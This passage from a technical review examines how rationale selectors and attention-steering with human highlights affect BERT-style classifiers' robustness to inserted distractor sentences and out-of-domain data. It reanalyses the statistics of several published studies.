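The table shows scores before and after these harder insertions, averaged over placing the sentence at the start and at the end. All the models use BERT, and the full-text model with highlights is a joint model. Scores are accuracy, except for SQuAD, which uses F1. SQuAD has no human highlights, so Chen and colleagues treated the sentence containing the answer as the highlight.

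| Dataset | Full text | Full text, highlights | Selector | Selector, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 91.9 → 77.1 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 87.0 → 57.3 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | – | 93.8 → 88.0 | – |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | – | 94.0 → 59.3 | – |

Chen and colleagues judge robustness by how far a model's score drops under attack, and the selector's score dropped less than the full-text model's on four of the five datasets. But the selector scored clearly higher under attack only on FEVER and the beer reviews. On MultiRC the two models scored almost the same under attack. On SQuAD the selector lost fewer points because it started 10 points lower, and it scored slightly worse than the full-text model under attack.

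Supervising the selector with human highlights made its drops larger, as Chen and colleagues report, but its scores under attack barely changed. The drops grew because the highlights improved performance on unaltered text by between 2.4 and 9.4 points. The supervision gave no protection against the inserted sentences.

In MultiRC, the supervised selector agreed better with the human evidence than the unsupervised one (an F1 of 36.1, compared with 15.8), but it also kept the inserted sentence more often (58.7%, compared with 35.8%). The inserted sentences resembled the kind people had highlighted as relevant to the question, and the highlights included no examples of sentences that only look relevant.

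The selector showed the same weakness on the hotel reviews, where it had no supervision. When the inserted sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", it kept the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so half the time. It had learned to select words about cleanliness whether or not they described the hotel. Position also mattered on SQuAD, where an insertion at the end of the paragraph lowered the selector's F1 from 77.1 to 72.1, while one at the start lowered it to 40.9.

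The selectors also had to keep a fixed share of each text, which was 70% of the sentences in SQuAD. This left them little room to exclude one sentence, which may partly explain the poor results on SQuAD.

### Teaching the selector what to ignore

Chen and colleagues then added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training passage and penalised the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, this raised accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0% without human highlights and from 81.4% to 86.1% with them. The penalty required no human annotation because it was already known which sentences had been added. The Wikipedia sentences did not resemble the test insertions, so the selector had learned something fairly general about irrelevant text.

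Zhang and colleagues trained models on the same attack they used for testing. Their program changed the names, numbers and other key words in the question, turned the altered question into a statement and inserted it at a random place in the passage. On MultiRC and FEVER, they compared ordinary models with selectors that learned from human highlights, from the positions of the inserted words, or from highlights on attacked passages. The table shows accuracy on attacked test passages.

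| Model and training | BERT, MultiRC | BERT, FEVER | RoBERTa, MultiRC | RoBERTa, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, ordinary passages | 62.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 83.0 |
| Full text, attacked passages added | 61.6 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Selector, human highlights | 64.4 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 85.7 |
| Selector, inserted words marked | 66.2 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 93.4 |
| Selector, attacked passages and human highlights | 69.4 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 93.4 |

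Human highlights alone helped in two cases and hurt in two. A selector trained on them kept 60% to 92% of the inserted words but only 8% to 18% of the rest of the passage, so the attack text was several times as likely as the original text to reach the classifier. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found on MultiRC.

When the training data marked the inserted words, the selector dropped at least 94% of them and kept at least 95% of the genuine text. Across all three datasets, including SQuAD, this training improved performance under attack by an average of 10.4 points over ordinary training. The average advantage was 2.4 points over a stronger baseline, a full-text model trained on the same attacked passages without the marks. Giving the full-text model ten attacked copies of each passage instead of one usually did not help.

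Adding human highlights to the attacked passages improved BERT on MultiRC but hurt RoBERTa. A selector trained to imitate human highlights keeps little text and can lose evidence. In one story, all five friends came to a party and Susan sent each of them a thank-you card. The model answered no when asked whether she sent five cards, because its selector had dropped the number of friends. When trained on highlights, BERT's selector kept 57.6% of the words people had highlighted in MultiRC, compared with 98.6% when trained only to drop inserted words.

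Zhang and colleagues tested only this one attack, which they also used in training. SQuAD was a partial exception, because people had rewritten the test insertions, and the selector still removed over 70% of the inserted words. These results don't show how the selector would perform in a new domain. A selector that keeps 95% of every genuine passage also keeps nearly all of its spurious features, such as genre words in a review.

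### How joint training can create a spurious correlation

A selector can also choose the wrong evidence while accuracy stays high. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that training a selector and classifier together can link a meaningless word to a label even if the dataset contains no such link.

Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews each contain a full stop and a comma, so the presence of either mark doesn't predict the label. The selector keeps one token from each review. Early in training, it happens to keep the full stop in 60 positive and 40 negative reviews, and the comma in the others. The classifier learns that a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative", which is right 60% of the time.

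The selector reads the whole review, so it can now reduce the shared loss by keeping the full stop whenever the review seems positive. If it judges 90% of the reviews correctly, the result is:

P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = 0.5

P(positive | the selector kept the full stop) = 0.9

The two networks together are 90% accurate, although the classifier never receives an opinion word. The selector does the classifying and encodes the label in the punctuation it selects. The selected text doesn't show what the selector based that label on, including any reliance on genre.

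Researchers had noticed such codes before. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which a selector that received a predicted label along with the text learned to choose a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that a selector could keep the first word of a text for one label and the first two words for the other. It could also add this signal to an otherwise sensible rationale.

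The code can even look like good evidence. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an example in which the selector decides that a text is negative because it mentions Iran, then passes the word "disappointed" to the classifier. Scoring the selector against human highlights would penalise it for choosing a full stop but reward it for choosing "disappointed".

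Liu and colleagues looked for the effect in beer reviews from which earlier researchers had removed known spurious correlations. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each text, without rewarding it for helping the classifier. A classifier trained on these arbitrary fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. However, the first classifier did poorly on validation data, so it may have just memorised its training fragments.

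Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the classifier give the wrong label. In the example, it would select the full stop in negative reviews, since the classifier labels a full stop "positive". The classifier then learns to give each label a probability of one half on the attacker's selections, while still learning the correct labels from the original selector's.

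Genuine evidence survives this because it is harder to find in reviews with the opposite label. Suppose that the attacker can take a positive cue from negative reviews q times as often as the selector takes it from positive ones. From Liu and colleagues' derivation, the classifier's confidence in "positive" settles at:

(1 + q/2) / (1 + q)

If a full stop appears in every review, q can be 1 and the confidence is 0.75. If "gripping" is a tenth as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, the confidence is about 0.95. The punctuation code still has some value under this calculation, but the selector can now lower the loss by switching to real evidence.

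With a small recurrent network, the remedy brought the selections closer to human highlights in all nine beer settings (three aspects of beer at three selection lengths). F1 rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points, and label accuracy by up to 5.5. The largest F1 gain overall was on hotel service, from 33.5 to 47.1, though label accuracy there fell by half a point. With BERT, the remedy raised F1 on beer appearance from 26.4 to 33.6, which is still low. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also reports that selection models built on pretrained language models choose worse rationales than those built on recurrent networks.

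Liu and colleagues also report that the attacker usually succeeded against the standard classifier but only about half the time after the remedy. Some of its successes against the standard classifier may not have involved a code, since a favourable review can contain a genuine complaint. The later figure is close to what the classifier was trained to produce. All the text results come from a single random seed, and no test used inserted text or a new domain, so the effect on robustness is unknown.

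In the staged model that Katakkar and colleagues used, the extractor gets no feedback from the final classifier, so training does not reward it for developing a code. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, also avoid rewarding a code, by training one network both to classify full texts and to mark the words that its own predictions depend on. However, this method has no filter, so an inserted sentence reaches the classifier along with everything else.

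## Steering attention toward highlighted words

Like joint extraction, explanation regularisation uses highlights to train a single network that reads the whole text. Attribution scores estimate how much each word contributed to the model's output, and training adds a penalty that grows as these scores depart from people's highlights. The trained model doesn't need highlights to classify new text.

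### The penalty for one sentence

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_classification + λ · L_explanation

The first term of the loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second term measures the distance between attribution scores and highlights, and λ sets its weight.

The scores usually come from attention or from gradients. BERT puts a special marker at the start of a text and predicts the label from the marker's final representation. Each layer updates the marker's representation with a weighted average of information from all positions in the text, and the weights, which sum to 1, can serve as scores. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. The common gradient method, input × gradient, takes the output's sensitivity to small changes in a word's vector (gradient saliency) and multiplies it by the vector itself.

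Highlights consist of ones and zeros, so researchers convert them into a target that also sums to 1, typically by dividing each value by the number of highlighted words. Suppose that an annotator highlights "utterly" and "dull" in a negative review, while the model attends mostly to "plot":

| | The | plot | was | utterly | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
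| Model's attention | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Three common distances give these penalties:

Squared error: 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.38

Absolute error: 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2

KL divergence: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3) = 1.06

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, its classification loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. With squared error and λ = 1, the total loss is 0.60. Moving attention from "plot" to "utterly" would lower it.

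The distances respond differently to the same change in attention. If the model splits its attention to the highlighted words evenly, with 0.2 on each, the squared error falls to 0.36 and the KL divergence to 0.92, but the absolute error stays at 1.2. As long as neither highlighted word exceeds its target, absolute error depends only on the total attention they receive, so it does not penalize the model for giving "dull" more weight than "utterly". KL divergence does not depend on how the remaining attention is spread over the other words.

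*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common, softer target, made by passing the ones and zeros through a softmax function. In this example, each highlighted word would get a target of 0.32 and each other word 0.12, so more than a third of the attention could stay on unhighlighted words without penalty.

### Penalising gradients on irrelevant features

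The gradient version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They asked for the opposite of a highlight, a mark on every feature that should not matter, and used this explanation loss:

L_explanation = Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )²

A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k. The loss pushes the gradients of marked features toward zero and does not penalize the others. Ross and colleagues did not try to enlarge the gradients of relevant features, because a model can rightly have small gradients on examples it classifies confidently, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

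Their clearest test used images of handwritten digits with a corner patch like the one in Teso and Kersting's clothing pictures. The patch's shade revealed the label only in training. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% accurate on the test images. Penalizing the network for relying on the patches raised test accuracy to about the 96% it reached on digits without patches. The annotations were perfect because the researchers had placed the patches themselves.

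Developers usually choose a setting such as λ by its accuracy on validation data, but validation data from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two losses are about equal in size. In their tests, values ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but a far larger λ lowered the network's accuracy to chance.

They also proposed a method for cases where nobody can say beforehand which features are irrelevant. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains a second model with the penalty applied to those features, and repeats. An expert then chooses among models that make correct predictions from different features. On the digits, one round restored accuracy, although nobody had identified the patches. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, their only text data,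 the influential words changed from round to round but test accuracy was unstable.

### Choosing attention heads in BERT

Selecting highlighted words lowered in-domain performance on NLI in Katakkar and colleagues' experiments. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) got better results by guiding attention toward such words. They trained on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which crowd workers highlighted words and wrote short explanations for the labels of about 550,000 training pairs.

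A program turned each written explanation into highlights by marking the words in the sentence pair that also appeared in the explanation, except stopwords such as "the". In one pair, a dog is swimming in the premise and asleep in bed in the hypothesis. The worker wrote that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims, so the program marked "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". The attention target was the average of the distribution from these marked words and the one from the workers' own highlights. On development data, the written explanations alone raised accuracy by 0.46 points, the workers' highlights alone by 0.52 and the two together by 0.57.

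Stacey and colleagues used a squared-error loss to guide the attention from BERT's classification marker in the final layer, which worked better than guiding earlier layers. They first guided each of the final layer's 12 heads separately to see which gave the largest improvement, then tried guiding the best one, three, six, nine or all 12. Guiding three worked best. Guiding all 12 also beat ordinary training, but by less, perhaps because heads do different jobs and lose this variety when they must all attend to the same words.

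The table shows accuracy averaged over 25 runs. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models.

| Test data | BERT | BERT, three heads guided | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 | Yes |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 | Yes |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 | Yes |
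| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 | Yes |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 | No |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 | Only before correction for multiple tests |

The gains on SNLI and MNLI are reliable but small. The gain of 0.40 percentage points on SNLI is about 39 of the 9,824 test pairs. The largest gain is on HANS, but the evidence for it is the weakest, and 58.42% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. On ANLI, both models did slightly worse than guessing among three labels. DeBERTa, a stronger model, improved on SNLI from 92.59% to 92.69%, which was statistically significant but amounts to about ten pairs. Stacey and colleagues give no out-of-domain results for DeBERTa.

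The choice of attention heads mattered mainly in-domain. Stacey and colleagues adapted an earlier method that uses KL divergence to guide the average of all heads. It gained only 0.22 points on SNLI but 0.87 on MNLI, where guiding three selected heads gave practically the same improvement.

Guidance also made BERT pay more attention to the premise. The premise and the separator after it received 23% of the marker's attention in the ordinary model and 51% when all twelve heads were guided. This could explain the gain on SNLI-hard, where the hypothesis alone is misleading. But another result suggests that attending to the premise was not enough. Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence, which preserved each sentence's share of the attention but put it on the wrong words. Accuracy on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI fell below that of the ordinary model. Herrewijnen and colleagues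 later found that, on other tasks, random words often helped about as much as highlighted ones.

### Attribution methods and distances compared

*ER-Test* (Brihi Joshi, Aaron Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared many versions of the penalty on unseen data. It combined three attribution methods (attention, input × gradient and a separately trained scoring model called UNIREX) with six distance measures. One of these measures, order loss, is zero when every highlighted word scores at least as high as every unhighlighted word.

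For sentiment, they trained BigBird, a relative of BERT for long texts, on sentences from SST. A program chose the highlights by using people's ratings of every phrase to find the smallest phrases responsible for a sentence's sentiment. For NLI, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI. The table gives selected results, averaged over three runs, as accuracy for sentiment and F1 for NLI. The long film reviews are those that Zaidan and colleagues highlighted.

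| Attribution and distance | SST (in-domain) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (in-domain) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient, squared error | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 79.0 | 54.2 |
| Gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
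| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Attention, squared error | 94.7 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 48.6 |
| UNIREX, absolute error | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

Absolute error did best overall on the unseen sentiment data with each attribution method. Joshi and colleagues suggest that highlighted words differ in importance and that absolute error allows for this, whereas stricter distances penalize every departure from the highlights and order loss constrains the model too little. This agrees with the five-word example, where absolute error allowed an uneven split between "utterly" and "dull". For NLI, no distance was consistently best. Order loss with gradients had the highest score on MNLI but did worse than training without highlights on all three sentiment sources.

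Joshi and colleagues report that no setting significantly improved in-domain performance, but several, such as gradients with absolute error, significantly improved performance on unseen data. Herrewijnen and colleagues interpret the results more narrowly, attributing significant out-of-domain gains only to absolute error.

The published averages do not support this for sentiment. Joshi and colleagues report using a one-sided Welch's t-test with a threshold of 0.05. Applying that test to their means and standard deviations for gradients with absolute error gives p-values between 0.12 and 0.15 on Amazon, Yelp and the long film reviews. The baseline varied too much for three runs to show whether the method helped, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points on the long reviews. By the same calculation, some of the gains on MNLI are significant, but so are some in-domain gains on e-SNLI, which contradicts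 the paper's statement.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024), a larger replication, found smaller effects. Ferreira and colleagues trained the same kind of model 15 times per setting on SST. Guiding attention with absolute error raised F1 by 2.1 points on the long film reviews and 0.7 on Yelp, where Joshi and colleagues had found accuracy gains of 6.3 and 2.7. The benefit came partly from fewer runs generalising badly. Ferreira and colleagues doubt that the benefit comes from greater reliance on the highlighted words.

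The MNLI gains look large but start from a weak model. With gradients and order loss, F1 rose by 9 points to 55.3%. By comparison, Stacey and colleagues' ordinary BERT, also trained on SNLI pairs, was about 72% accurate on MNLI without guidance.

Joshi and colleagues also tested models on IMDb reviews that people had edited to change the sentiment, measuring how often a model classified both the original and its edited versions correctly. This rate rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with gradients and absolute error. On a similar NLI test, it was 16.8% without highlights and 17.5% with them, so the models still failed on most groups of related examples.

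### How many highlights the penalty needs

A fixed word list did about as well as highlights chosen for each sentence. Joshi and colleagues replaced the SST highlights with two published lexicons of sentiment words and treated every listed word as highlighted. With gradients and absolute error, accuracy was 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on the long film reviews, all within half a point of the results with individual highlights. Individual highlights may therefore teach a sentiment model little more than that opinion words matter, which it could learn from a lexicon without new annotation. Katakkar and colleagues' results suggest that a word list would be much less useful for NLI. Even for sentiment, the lexicons did worse than individual highlights on short template-based tests of abilities such as handling negation.

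When only some training sentences had highlights, accuracy did not rise steadily as more sentences were highlighted. Joshi and colleagues chose which sentences to highlight either at random or by picking those where no word had a high attribution score in an ordinary model. The next table shows accuracy averaged over the three unseen sentiment sources, again with gradients and absolute error.

| Share of sentences highlighted | Chosen at random | Chosen by low scores |
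|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 5% | 92.4 | 94.4 |
| 15% | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| 50% | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| 100% | 94.0 | 94.0 |

When sentences were selected for their low scores, highlighting words in one sentence in twenty worked slightly better than highlighting words in all of them. Adding highlights to more sentences made the results worse, and they improved again only when every sentence had highlights. Joshi and colleagues call this counterintuitive. If the content of the highlights drives the improvement, it is hard to see why ten times as many should help less. Chance may explain some of this, since results for the same setting often differed by several points between runs.

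The comparison of annotation time has the same weakness. Crowd workers took 141 seconds on average to label a sentence, 110 seconds to highlight one whose label they already knew, and 263 seconds to do both, which roughly agrees with the doubling that Zaidan and colleagues measured. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, Joshi and colleagues found that 30 minutes of highlighting (16 sentences) helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 sentences). They suggest that labels from new annotators clash at first with the original ones. But in the same experiment, adding just four labelled sentences lowered the share of IMDb reviews that the model classified correctly in both original and edited form from 71.8% to 68.2%, with a standard deviation of ten points. Four sentences are unlikely to have caused that drop, so differences of this size may mean little.

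### Whether informative highlights help more

If only some highlights are worth paying for, a way to identify them in advance would be useful. One obvious candidate is how well the highlighted words support the label on their own. Researchers call this sufficiency and compute it from a trained model's probability for the correct label y, given the full text x and then only the highlighted words r:

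sufficiency = P(y | x) − P(y | r)

Despite the name "sufficiency", a lower value means the highlights suffice better. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.80 for "The plot was utterly dull" and 0.95 for "utterly dull", the value is −0.15, because the other words only weakened the prediction. A value near zero means the rest of the text adds little, and a high value means it contributes a lot. For this reason, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) rename the measure "contextual impact" in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*.

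They tested whether it predicts the benefit of guiding attention. Their six datasets yielded 14 tasks, including sentiment on SST, NLI on e-SNLI, detecting hate speech, and detecting arguments on topics such as the minimum wage. Eight were simpler, such as deciding whether a sentence mentions an organisation, with the organisation's name highlighted. They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, three times per task with and without a penalty on final-layer attention.

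Guidance raised the average F1 score in about half of the 56 combinations of model and task. Kamp and colleagues also give 95% confidence intervals for the ratio of guided to unguided performance. Eleven intervals lie entirely above 1 (five for BERT, none for GPT-Neo), and six lie entirely below 1. The researchers advise caution because each interval is based on three runs.

The best result for robustness was on arguments about topics absent from the training data, where guidance raised BERT's F1 from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.82 it reached on familiar topics. The other three models did worse on the new topics with guidance than without it, so BERT's gain does not seem to come from the highlights alone. ModernBERT had the largest relative gain in the study, 22% on hate speech, but its F1 rose only from 0.50 to 0.61, which is below BERT's 0.66 without guidance. On e-SNLI, BERT showed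 no clear change. This is consistent with Stacey and colleagues' gain of 0.4 points, which is too small to detect in three runs.

Sufficiency did not reliably predict these results. Across datasets, BERT tended to benefit more where the highlights were more informative on their own, but there were only six data points (correlation −0.49, p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to identify the highlighted words.

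Kamp and colleagues found that guided BERT and GPT-Neo were right more often on individual examples with higher sufficiency values, where context contributed more, which was the reverse of what they had expected. On the new argument topics, guided BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of examples with the highest values than on the tenth with the lowest. They conclude that sufficiency measures how highlights interact with the surrounding text rather than how informative the highlights are.

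Much of this pattern follows from the formula. A value above 0.5 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 for the full text, which makes its prediction right. In a task with two labels, a value below −0.5 guarantees a wrong prediction. Kamp and colleagues observed these two thresholds for BERT on arguments. A high value therefore partly reflects that the model already classifies the example correctly, whatever the quality of its highlights.

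Several people had marked each text in the hate speech data, so Kamp and colleagues could also compare generous and strict highlighting. The generous version kept every word that anyone had marked, and the strict version kept only words that everyone had marked. The guided models scored about the same with either version, or slightly better with the strict one. ModernBERT scored about 0.61 with generous highlighting and 0.62 with strict, and Pythia scored about 0.62 and 0.64. Kamp and colleagues prefer the generous version because it mostly gave larger improvements over unguided training. But the unguided models were trained without highlights, so their scores in the two versions should differ only by chance, and those scores happened to be lower in the generous version for BERT, ModernBERT and Pythia.

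## Do highlights help because the model uses them?

Steering a model's attention toward highlighted words is supposed to make the model rely on those words when it classifies a text, which should in turn make it more accurate on data from other sources. The accuracy gains that researchers first reported do not establish either effect, because the penalty used to steer attention can also improve accuracy by making training more stable or by stopping the model from memorising its examples, and neither benefit depends on which words people marked.

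Ferreira and colleagues tested the argument by measuring reliance with attribution methods not used in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested it by replacing the highlighted words with randomly chosen ones.

### Checking reliance with other attribution methods

Plausibility is how closely attribution scores match human highlights, while faithfulness is how well they reflect what the model used. If training penalises a set of scores for departing from the highlights, a closer match afterwards may show only that the penalty worked on those scores. Ferreira and colleagues therefore guided the scores from one attribution method at a time and examined those from several others.

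In their 15-seed experiment on SST, they steered final-layer attention, input × gradient, or attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. They used ALTI and DecompX, which follow each word's contribution through the whole network, only for measurement. Their main measure of plausibility is the chance that a random highlighted word scores higher than a random unhighlighted one, so 50% means the scores are unrelated to the highlights. The table shows this measure for in-domain sentences.

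| Steered method | Attention | Rollout | Gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |

Without steering, final-layer attention favoured words that were not highlighted. Steering raised attention's plausibility by 43 points but ALTI's by only 5.5, and the other methods' scores hardly changed. For every method except attention, the word rankings from steered and unsteered models also agreed about as closely as those from two unsteered models with different seeds.

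Attention steering raised average F1 by 2.1 points on the long film reviews, 0.7 on Yelp, 0.7 on IMDb and 0.2 on Amazon, but it did not improve in-domain F1. Welch's t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.025 for Yelp and more than 0.1 for each of the others, so the evidence for a gain is weak even with 15 seeds.

Steering rollout gave similar gains, including 1.7 points on the long film reviews and 0.7 on IMDb. But plausibility changed by at most 1.4 points for any method, and rose by only 0.8 for rollout itself. If these gains are real, they came without a measurable increase in the model's reliance on the highlighted words.

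### How a model can satisfy the penalty in its last layer

Final-layer attention covers only the last step of the computation. By then, the earlier layers have mixed information from other words into each word's vector, so attention to the position of "dull" doesn't necessarily mean that the model is using the word "dull".

Suppose a two-layer network reads a negative review containing the phrase "dull horror", and a person has highlighted "dull". In the first layer, the classification marker attends only to "horror", "horror" attends only to itself, and "dull" gives 0.8 of its attention to "horror" and 0.2 to itself. In the second layer, the marker attends only to "dull". A penalty on the second layer is zero because its attention matches the highlight exactly.

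Rollout estimates where the information came from. Each layer also passes along a copy of the vector it received, so rollout averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, then multiplies the results:

R = (½A₂ + ½I)(½A₁ + ½I)

The marker's row in R has 0.45 for "horror", 0.30 for "dull" and 0.25 for the marker itself. By this estimate, the model relies more on the genre word than on the highlighted word, even though it satisfies the penalty perfectly. Rollout is an approximation because it uses the attention weights but not the contents of the vectors.

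The layer-by-layer results fit this explanation. Attention steering raised plausibility in the top layer but left the lower layers mostly unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues call this hacking the explanation loss. It probably happens because changing the last layer is the easiest way for training to lower the penalty.

### Forcing the model to rely on highlighted words

Rollout and gradient scores depend on every layer, so a penalty on them is harder to satisfy in this way. But in ordinary training the penalty on rollout stayed high. The network could satisfy it, since training on the penalty without the classification loss raised rollout's plausibility to 89.4%. But Ferreira and colleagues had chosen λ from three values between 0.6 and 1.4 by its effect on classification loss. Choosing it this way favours models that leave the penalty unsatisfied. When they raised λ as far as 100, the explanation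 loss fell and the classification loss rose.

They then replaced the weighted sum with a limit:

minimise L_classification, subject to L_explanation ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest explanation loss the network reached when trained on that loss alone. Under this limit, the model cannot improve its classification by matching the highlights poorly. The next table gives plausibility by two methods and F1 on each test set.

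| Method under the limit | Rollout plausibility | DecompX plausibility | SST (in-domain) | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention | 28.2 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Gradient | 42.9 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

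The limit on attention raised attention's own plausibility to 87.6% but had almost no effect on rollout or DecompX. It cost nothing in-domain, as one would expect if the model only had to rearrange its last layer. It also brought no clear gain elsewhere. (The paper's summary lists its effect on out-of-domain F1 as positive, but the averages fell on three of the four sources.)

The limit on rollout changed reliance. Plausibility rose as measured by every method, including DecompX, which was not used in training, but F1 fell on all five test sets. The limit on gradients changed reliance less and lowered F1 more, with a loss of 15 points on the long film reviews. The standard deviation there was also 15 points, so some runs must have failed badly.

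Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on highlighted words does not seem to cause the out-of-domain improvements. Their evidence is good for ordinary steering, because the small gains appeared where reliance had barely changed. It is less clear that such reliance harms robustness. The limit on rollout lowered in-domain performance by 3.3 points, more than on any outside source, so the model became worse at sentiment in general rather than at unfamiliar data in particular. The limit on gradients lowered performance more on outside sources than in-domain.

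Both limits are also severe, because they discourage the model from using any unhighlighted word. A program derived these highlights from ratings of phrases, and words outside them can still affect the sentiment, so a model that has to disregard those words may lose useful context. A milder increase in reliance on highlighted words might have helped, but ordinary training with rollout or gradients did not produce one.

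Ferreira and colleagues also found that, across individual runs, neither in-domain F1 nor in-domain plausibility predicted which models would do best on other sources. Plausibility on those other sources did not predict this either, although they could measure it only on the long film reviews and on 50 Yelp reviews they had highlighted with help from Llama 3. All these results come from one pretrained model and one task.

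### Random words in place of highlights

If the gains don't depend on the model using the highlights, the choice of highlighted words may not matter. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this with BERT and DeBERTa on long film reviews, SST, hate speech and stance detection (deciding whether a text is for or against something). They trained on 100, 200 or 500 examples and on each full dataset, using three seeds.

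As a control, they steered the model toward randomly chosen words, using the same number as people had highlighted in each training text. They took these from the unhighlighted words whenever there were enough. They used five distances, including one that penalises attention outside the chosen words.

The table shows F1 on Yelp for BERT trained on the long film reviews. Without steering, F1 was .53 with 500 training reviews and .79 with all 1,472.

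| Distance | 500 reviews, highlights | 500 reviews, random words | 1,472 reviews, highlights | 1,472 reviews, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outside chosen words | .78 | .77 | .80 | .78 |
| KL divergence | .80 | .78 | .80 | .80 |
| Absolute error | .64 | .72 | .82 | .81 |
| Squared error | .79 | .69 | .79 | .78 |
| Order loss | .78 | .75 | .80 | .78 |

With 500 reviews, steering raised F1 by about 20 points on average, and steering with random words did nearly as well as steering with highlights. With all the reviews, neither kind of steering made much difference. Part of the 20-point gain comes from an unstable baseline. Unsteered BERT trained on 500 reviews averaged only .74 in-domain, with a standard deviation of .16, so at least one of its three runs probably failed to learn the task well.

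The results varied a lot when labels were scarcest. With squared error and 100 training reviews, steering with highlights scored .68 on Yelp and steering with random words scored .42. With 200 reviews, random words did better, scoring .54 to the highlights' .45. Steering hurt DeBERTa when it was trained on all the film reviews. On consumer product reviews, steering with highlights lowered its F1 from .64 to between .35 and .54, depending on the distance measure.

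These findings make earlier gains harder to interpret. For example, Kamp and colleagues did not test random words, so some of the gains they found may not have come from the highlights.

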